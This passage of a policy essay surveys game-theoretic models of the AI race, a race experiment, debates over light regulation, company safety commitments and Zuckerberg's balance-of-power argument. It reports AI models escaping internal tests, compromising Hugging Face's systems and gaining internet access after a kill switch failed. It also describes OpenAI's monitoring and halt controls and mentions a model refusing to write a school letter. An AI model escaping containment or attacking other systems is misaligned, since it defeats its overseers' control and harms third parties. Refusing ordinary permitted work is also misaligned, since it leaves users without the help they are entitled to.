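| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The third row is the most worrying because two fairly friendly teams go from perfect safety to roughly even odds of disaster just by learning how capable they are. AI companies now publish test scores with every new model, so they are much nearer the right-hand column than the left. But Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to make an agreement.

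Adding teams increases the danger in the left and right columns whatever the other numbers are. In the middle column, adding teams can lower the danger when talent matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Another model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), gives a similar result about the number of firms. Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Both models count against having many builders, at least while they all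 race towards the same prize.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI settles everything, so a team that comes second gets no other chance, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. It also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, because no team can decline to compete or make its restraint conditional on another's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could change the outcome by merging, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, all of which reduce the enmity between teams (e) or the number of teams (n).

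### Two kinds of dilemma

Later models often replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and holding back. The result then depends on the order of four payoffs. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same game between two countries can take either of two forms. Let A be the value of getting AGI first and B the value of getting it second. Let x be the chance that a country that holds back still beats a rival that races, and let c be a cost both countries bear if either races.

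Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, which are invented numbers. If c = 1, each country's own payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 3 |
| Race | 7 | 5 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Both countries race and get 5, although both could have had 6. If c = 3, the payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 5 | 3 |

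Each country now does best by matching the other's choice, which makes this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Two outcomes are stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the benefit of a head start, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c, and a trust dilemma when it is less than c.

A trust dilemma can still require a great deal of trust. In the second table, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. That threshold is the benefit of a head start (2) divided by the shared cost (3), so a shared cost of 20 would lower it to 10%. But no shared cost is large enough to justify holding back against a rival that is certain to race, because in this model the rival's racing already imposes the whole cost on both countries.

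Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can punish one that cheats by racing from then on, and they benefit from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. They can keep cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma if AGI is probably far off and careful development benefits them more in the meantime than mutual racing. As AGI gets closer, countries have more reason to try to come first and are less deterred by the threat of punishment.

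A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates how likely a loss of control must be for mutual restraint to be stable. Let W be what the winner gains compared with nobody building superintelligence, D the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the chance that it does. Racing against a country that holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD. Mutual restraint is stable if this value is negative, which requires q to be more than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if D equals W, and 10% if D is nine times as large as W.

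The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He wrote that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI and firing it are the same act. The calculation shows that his figure holds only for people who think doom is about as bad as victory is good. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, since that matters only if the rival builds AGI. But the severity of that loss does affect how much trust a country needs before it can safely hold back, so Ash's fear of a secret project remains a serious problem.

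The size of W is also debatable. A commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to stop ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living for a very long time. This repeats the argument about what is lost by waiting, and it raises the threshold.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who accept the case for racing should conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then consider what would happen to a country that started a project to build superintelligence.

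The builder's rival might attack before the project was finished, as Rendall and colleagues also fear. The builder could avoid this only if the rival hadn't grasped the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it might win the race itself. But there would be no reason to race a rival that hadn't grasped the stakes, and hiding enormous data centres is unlikely to work. A rival that thinks it might win must be so close behind that nobody has time to spare for safety. Tighter security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the work has more reason to use force.

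If the builder got past that danger, it would have to control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman, who don't estimate the chance of failure, point out that an advantage over every other army and AI system probably requires a very rapid jump in capability, since gradual progress would give others time to catch up. A rapid jump also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country's institutions.

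They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and mutual racing a payoff of 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, so they say verification could be far from perfect. The threshold is low because 10 is so much larger than the other payoffs. The numbers are only illustrative.

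In another of their examples, the decision to build superintelligence depends on what a rival is likely to do. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If the United States cared only about its survival, it would build, because that is the smaller risk. If inspections lowered the chance of China building to below 10%, it would not.

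The argument is good against someone who expects a sudden leap in capability and a hostile, well-informed rival, but it has two weaknesses. First, a country that secretly broke an agreement would have no competitor pressing it, so it might have time to be careful, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a lead. If that time made control likely, cheating would be the better choice and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a leap that fast leaves little time even for a builder with no rival. Second, an extreme concentration of power is a disaster for a democracy, but the leaders deciding whether to race would hold that power and may not see it as a harm.

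### When a country would pause for its own sake

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculated how bad a loss of control would have to be for self-interested states to choose a moratorium. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it can be made safe. Dung is another co-author.

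A state in their model either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and a better chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. (W here is the size of the winner's advantage over the loser.) A further number, σ, makes the winner harder to predict. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

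| | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even if the rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds they face a trust dilemma, and above the second each pauses whatever the other does. Abraham and colleagues' model has no equivalent of that last case, because in their model a single racer causes the full harm to everyone. In this model, a state that pauses might still win, and there is no catastrophe if it does, so pausing reduces the danger even if the rival races.

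These thresholds don't look very high. In the first row, the gap between losing and a catastrophe has to be 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing, and most people would surely say that human extinction is worse than that. But the thresholds depend on the assumed risk, and the first one rises from 1.6 to 2.9 if the risk is 5% instead of 15%. The result is also closer to Armstrong and colleagues' findings than it seems. The first threshold is an enmity of about 0.39 on their scale, and they had already found that two teams with that little enmity may choose full safety.

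Equal capability is a special case. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower races, because the leader would probably win anyway and the follower sees racing as its only chance. With the first row's values and a lead of 0.2, slightly more than racing can gain, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader's restraint is then not enough to stop the follower from racing, and someone has to change what the follower stands to gain or lose.

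Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. In their formula, however, someone always builds it, and σ only affects who does. They base their claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume on separate signs of growing concern, such as open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These show that many people are worried, but they are much weaker evidence of how a president would weigh a catastrophe against losing to China, and the American government's slogans since 2025 have been about winning.

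Other recent models also find that large enough shared dangers can change the players' incentives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzed a series of games between the United States and China and found that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why the two countries are speeding up while admitting that the result might be catastrophic. Under standard investment theory, they should wait when so much is uncertain, but Tan models each as fearing that the other will move first.

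### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a race, whereas game theorists assume that players calculate. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a technological race against the other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

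The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The figure was 64% in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56% in each of the other two. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, compared with about 27 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who always chose Safe would lose to an opponent who chose Unsafe even once.

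The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made practically no difference, and players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race. The findings in the paper's title came from later, exploratory analysis.

The strongest of these is that people copied their rivals. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it next (log-odds coefficients of 0.61 to 0.86). The pre-registered type of analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent copying may come from differences in recklessness between pairs.

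The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being a step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). All the factors together explained very little of the variation between decisions.

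Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits, including that one round's choice can't be shown to have caused the next. The most important limits are that every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people take more risks with competition than without it, and that the setback hurt only the winner, whereas the danger in the models falls on everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that people in a race pay attention to each other at least as much as to the size of the risk, which is a reason to expect that one careless competitor could make others careless too.

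### From models to governments and companies

Nobody can measure enmity, or how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a rival's victory, so nobody can use these models to work out how likely a disaster is or which game the United States and China are playing. The models are useful for showing which conclusions follow from which beliefs. Someone who says that racing is rational whatever the other side does is making a claim about c, or about W and D, and others can ask them to defend it.

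The United States may also see a trust dilemma but think that China sees a prisoner's dilemma. It would then expect China to race, and its best reply would be to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* warns that talk of a race can help create one, and this is one way that could happen. The Chinese warnings about loss of control therefore have some practical importance if American officials believe them.

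Models that treat a country as a single player leave out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party in the United States is also trying to win the next election, which may favour short-term choices. Companies have customers, employees, courts and reputations to consider, and their record is better evidence of how they behave than any payoff table. The assumption that carelessness brings speed could also be wrong. Abraham and colleagues mention that rapid development might cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then slow the company or country responsible.

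The assumption that least fits the present situation is that the race has one winner, whose AI determines the outcome. Leads are only a few months long, so several companies are likely to reach any dangerous level of capability at about the same time. The winner would then gain less from being careful, because a careless competitor may build the next such system. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author adds that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, then at high enough levels of risk each side would do best to hold back, regardless of what the other did.

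## The case for light regulation and how companies behave under it

In most of the race models, everyone would be safer if all the competitors were equally careful, and a law might make them so. Supporters of light regulation think such a law would do more harm than good. They expect rules to slow down the countries that obey them and to protect the largest companies. They also expect legislators to write today's half-understood tests into law, and to leave control of AI with the few people regulators allow to build it.

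### What light regulation would still regulate

Few prominent supporters of light regulation want no rules at all. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg opposes any policy that slows American releases, a fixed timetable for government review, and limits on open models, including foreign ones. But he wants chip export controls, which restrict what some of America's largest companies may sell, and he supports controls on the physical production of dangerous materials. He also proposes that laboratories lend engineers to the American government and give it checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the model.

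Zuckerberg wants the government to see models early but to have no routine power to hold them back, which would leave that decision to the company. "Minimal regulation" therefore doesn't quite describe his position. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them, although he acknowledges that Meta is still founder-controlled.

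Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he proposed letting anyone develop a model and regulating what people do with it. People who caused harm would be liable for it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need a safety audit first.

### How rules could make things worse

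The most common complaint is delay. Zuckerberg warns against even a month's delay because he values a two-month lead. But he also says, though people rarely quote it, that taking more time might lead to safer solutions if American laboratories were more than a few months ahead. His argument is stronger against a pause in research than against a review before release, because a company waiting for approval can keep building its next model. If officials had the checkpoints he wants to give them, they could do much of the review before training finished.

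Critics also complain that regulation protects incumbents. Andreessen's 2023 essay compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they profited from it. He warned that large AI companies would use sincere fears about the technology to obtain a government-protected cartel. Compliance also has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

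Amodei asks for much stricter rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but he also supports the argument about immature standards. He grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people usually can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers.

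His company's experience supports him. Anthropic (2026) had set capability levels in advance that would trigger stricter safeguards, and found them far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A law that had fixed those levels in 2023 would have had the same problem. A law could instead require a company to make a convincing argument that its model is safe and leave the choice of tests open, which is what Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry.

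Howard's main worry about a proposal for standards and licences for the most capable models was that it would concentrate power. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than they can make a pen that can't write a blackmail letter. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model and would use it to build better ones, so their advantage would grow. Everyone who wants power would then try to steal the model or get a job near it, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

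He also thought that governments couldn't enforce limits on training without spying on private computers, since gamers could pool their graphics cards to train a model together. This argument looks less convincing now that the largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts, though it could matter again if training became much cheaper.

Howard's alternative has a more serious problem. He wrote that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to do this. Howard could reply that running a test counts as use, but then regulating use would mean regulating what companies do inside their own laboratories.

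### Abiri's reply

The law professor Gilad Abiri takes on the national-security case for light regulation directly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that each month of extra speed does more for a country's security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so governments should win first and write the rules later. He doesn't dispute that security matters or that countries are competing. He asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure, and argues that this requires three things to be true:

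1. Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than rapid, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes that a lead in AI would last. He cites Stanford figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. It narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. (The gap had widened slightly, to 2.7%, in the 2026 edition of the Stanford figures.) Abiri concludes that governments are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

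This argument is persuasive against anyone who expects a lead to last for years. It doesn't refute Zuckerberg, who agrees that leads are short, which is why he thinks a month matters. Abiri and Zuckerberg disagree about what a lead of a few months is worth, and Abiri accepts that his case depends on this.

His evidence that rules do little to hold companies back is weaker. He reports that companies in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision raised 15% more funding, that the typical approval time for American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months, and that European AI investment grew by 80% in 2024 despite the EU's AI Act. But the British scheme offered companies a regulator's help, which is different from needing its permission. The drug figures show that a slow regulator can get faster, but a 9.9-month review would last longer than the average American lead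 of seven months. The AI Act's main duties had not yet taken effect in 2024.

Abiri also points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. This is good evidence that American companies don't face an unregulated rival, but it also supports the claim he is trying to rebut, that safety reviews can be slow. He adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once regulators had standardised the documents, so the long delay may have happened because the process was new.

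On the third point, Abiri takes the dangers in the order he expects them. The first is AI-made disinformation, and he thinks the near-term defences are labels showing where a picture came from, disclosure of how platforms rank content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Next come biological weapons, where the defences include checking orders for synthetic DNA. Later there may be systems that nobody can control. Most of these defences require laws, so a government that deregulates to gain speed also gives up its protection.

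This argument works best for biological weapons, because being ahead of China doesn't stop a terrorist from ordering DNA. But a person can support DNA screening and still oppose a review that delays new models, and Zuckerberg roughly holds both views. Abiri's essay is a good reply to politicians who treat all AI regulation as a handicap, but a weaker one to people who object only to rules that delay releases.

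### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until recently, most countries had few binding rules for frontier models, so the companies' conduct is evidence of what light regulation produces. Anthropic made the most demanding promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards.

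Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is very close to Alexander's argument about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, except that Anthropic concluded that Dr. Good should keep up. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

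Version 3.0 replaced the promise with conditional promises. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It would also delay if every competitor at that level had strong safety measures and its own were worse. If a single competitor adopted a better safeguard that was easy to copy, Anthropic would try to match it but might not delay anything.

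This strategy of being as careful as the others is sensible in a trust dilemma, but its conditions will rarely hold. With several companies so close together, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is the sole leader, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from its promise to match the rest. Anthropic has revised the policy three times since and lists version 3.3, which took effect in May, as the latest.

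According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and some now regard every lab's safety commitments as worthless. Anthropic can answer that it announced the change before reaching the levels it was worried about. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because keeping it might become hard, and the promise was only worth having for that situation.

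### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did stop some of its work. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it was slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. It had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on the newest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

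The company used the time to strengthen its defences and test them by attacking them itself. Under the new procedure, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

Another model got out a month later, on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

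For comparison with these pauses, Zuckerberg calls a two-month advantage valuable, and Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China at seven months.

| Delay | Share of a two-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| September pause (11 days) | 18% | 5% |
| August pause (14 days) | 23% | 7% |
| Both pauses (25 days) | 41% | 12% |
| One month | 50% | 14% |

The figures for the pauses are rough. Counting each day of pausing as a full day of lost progress overstates the loss, because OpenAI's other work continued, but the figures also leave out the longer hold on its largest run. Even so, OpenAI voluntarily gave up close to the month that Zuckerberg warns about.

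The loss to the United States was probably smaller than the loss to OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, so at least one American company near the frontier kept going. A government-imposed pause on all companies would hurt the country more, but it would remove much of Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise.

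Monitoring may delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If OpenAI couldn't add more chips, every 55-day training run would take 11 days longer. With more chips, it would lose money instead, and it has said it won't pass the cost on to customers.

### Restricted releases and outside evaluators

Companies have also held back models that are good at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for such a model. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more OpenAI staff could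 use it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. In November Anthropic went further and offered one underlying model in two forms, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

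This is a sensible precaution, and it also closely resembles the arrangement Howard feared, in which most people get a restricted service and a chosen few get something closer to the full model. Howard was right that safety concerns would lead to unequal access, but this happened without a licensing board, and under light regulation a company chooses who qualifies.

Outside evaluators have gained more access over the past year. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

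In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than those METR had in June, but they still depend on the continued goodwill of the company being evaluated.

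A dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that all three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

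Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, evaluators will learn less, because they rely on employees to tell them where to look.

### Racing to the bottom or to the top

In a race to the bottom, a company lowers its precautions because its competitors' precautions are lower. Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest example, since the company named competition as a reason. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, but it committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it had found affordable. The change is therefore evidence that competition weakens promises, but only indirect evidence that it weakens the safeguards in use.

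Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's precautions. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies built similar filters against questions about biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, but the order of events supports its account. The agreements with evaluators might be another example of copying, since OpenAI announced its own a month after Anthropic did. But both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, and either might have acted without the other.

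OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence for either kind of race because they followed its own failures. A company whose model has just broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also did not match the August pause. These cases suggest that companies copy easy precautions, take burdensome ones after an accident, and avoid any that might put them behind competitors. If that is right, voluntary safety will fail when a long delay is needed before anything has visibly gone wrong.

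Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. OpenAI has changed its position. According to Abiri, it asked the federal government in March 2025 for relief from 781 proposed state AI bills in exchange for a voluntary partnership. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills, including some OpenAI had earlier declined to support.

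Amodei wants the government to regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

Andreessen would call these companies bootleggers, since they can afford the rules they are asking for. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and exempt start-ups. That would protect small companies while they stayed small, but a company about to catch up with OpenAI would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

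### The law in December 2026

When Lehane wrote in September, the United States had no mandatory federal safety requirements for frontier models, and he urged Congress to pass some before it adjourned. Federal policy had moved a long way towards light regulation in 2025, when President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI. It has since moved back a little, and Amodei welcomed a later Trump order as a step towards a greater role for government. Congress also rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, leaving states free to act.

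California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed SB 315, and Amodei describes both as transparency laws like California's. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. They don't give officials the power to approve or reject a model before release, so Zuckerberg's objection to delay hardly applies to them.

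The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, European law has the same gap as Howard's proposal.

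The transparency rules seem to cost little for companies that already had safety policies, because legislators based the rules on those policies. OpenAI (2026) complied with the Californian and European requirements by publishing a document that applies parts of its existing framework. This suggests a low cost, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figure. The 20% overhead for monitoring was measured, but it comes from a safeguard that OpenAI adopted voluntarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this overhead will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A law requiring such monitoring would have the same effect, and would be a better example of what Andreessen warned about than any of the transparency laws.

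## How competing AI systems are supposed to check one another

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and most of the new American laws require disclosure without letting officials block a release. People who want to distribute AI widely are counting on AI systems to restrain one another instead. If one agent cheats, attacks or tries to take over, they expect agents working for other people to notice and stop it. Zuckerberg built his Meta essay around this idea, and the phrase "balance of power" appears in it 23 times, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

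### Zuckerberg's argument

1. People want different things, and many of their wishes conflict, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone.
2. Whoever controlled a single superintelligence would have absolute power, and people with absolute power have rarely used it well.
3. People and institutions with competing interests restrain one another, both economically and politically.
4. They will go on doing so if each of them has a superintelligent agent that shares their goals.
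5. Superintelligence should therefore go to as many people and businesses as possible, and several laboratories should build models with different values.

On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself, even for responsible reasons, because no other system could check it.

The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require every AI to be aligned. A safety plan that still works after some failures is better than one that needs perfection. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving system would pursue its own goals, but thinks this need not be harmful as long as people direct most of the world's intelligence.

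The first step is only partly right. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. An AI company seems to have no good reason to settle that question for a school. But people who disagree about testing mostly agree that they don't want an AI to kill them, so a system could protect everyone even if some people disliked it. Zuckerberg's own agents would have "legal and safety boundaries", and somebody has to choose those for all users.

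The third step is true of many societies, but rivals don't always restrain one another peacefully. Newton's reply in Platformer takes its title from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which a family with a monopoly on dragons keeps a brutal peace until it splits and fights a ruinous civil war. Fiction is poor evidence, but Europe also had a balance of power in 1914 and still went to war.

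### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg argues that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side can often afford much better help than the other.

AI could reduce inequality in access to legal help. *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (Bibas, 2025) argues that the American legal system works for disputes worth perhaps $50,000 or more, while many people with smaller disputes can't afford the help they need. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, adds that unequal trial costs distort out-of-court settlements, and that more productive legal work could help the system do justice.

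The gain in efficiency is less certain. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that when both sides get a better tool, both tend to do more with it. When documents became digital, litigants used the volume of documents to put a greater burden on their opponents. Judges also still work at human speed. Two superintelligent lawyers might therefore make a trial fairer without making it cheaper, or produce more excellent arguments than a judge has time to read.

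The AI lawyers on each side might not be equal either, because a company could afford a far better one than its customer could. Zuckerberg promises free AI agents for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. In his commentary on the Meta essay, Jeremy Daly objects that an auction gives computing power to whoever pays most, and that litigating a major case takes much more of it than planning weekend recipes.

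The example also assumes a working court. Opposing lawyers check each other because a judge decides the case, both must follow the same procedure, the defendant gets time to reply, and the police will enforce the result. Wide access to AI could make a working institution fairer, but it doesn't create one. If two feuding families had no courts, giving each a brilliant lawyer would not stop them from shooting each other.

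Zuckerberg also assumes that each lawyer is loyal to its client. Two lawyers who put their own interests first could agree on a settlement that suited them both, and clients who knew much less law might never find out.

### What mass use can reveal

Zuckerberg responds to doubts about loyalty by claiming that mass adoption would show that alignment had been solved. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes the economist Robin Hanson making a related argument. He says that when an AI's values are wrong, the harm falls mostly on its makers and customers, so both have good reason to monitor and test it.

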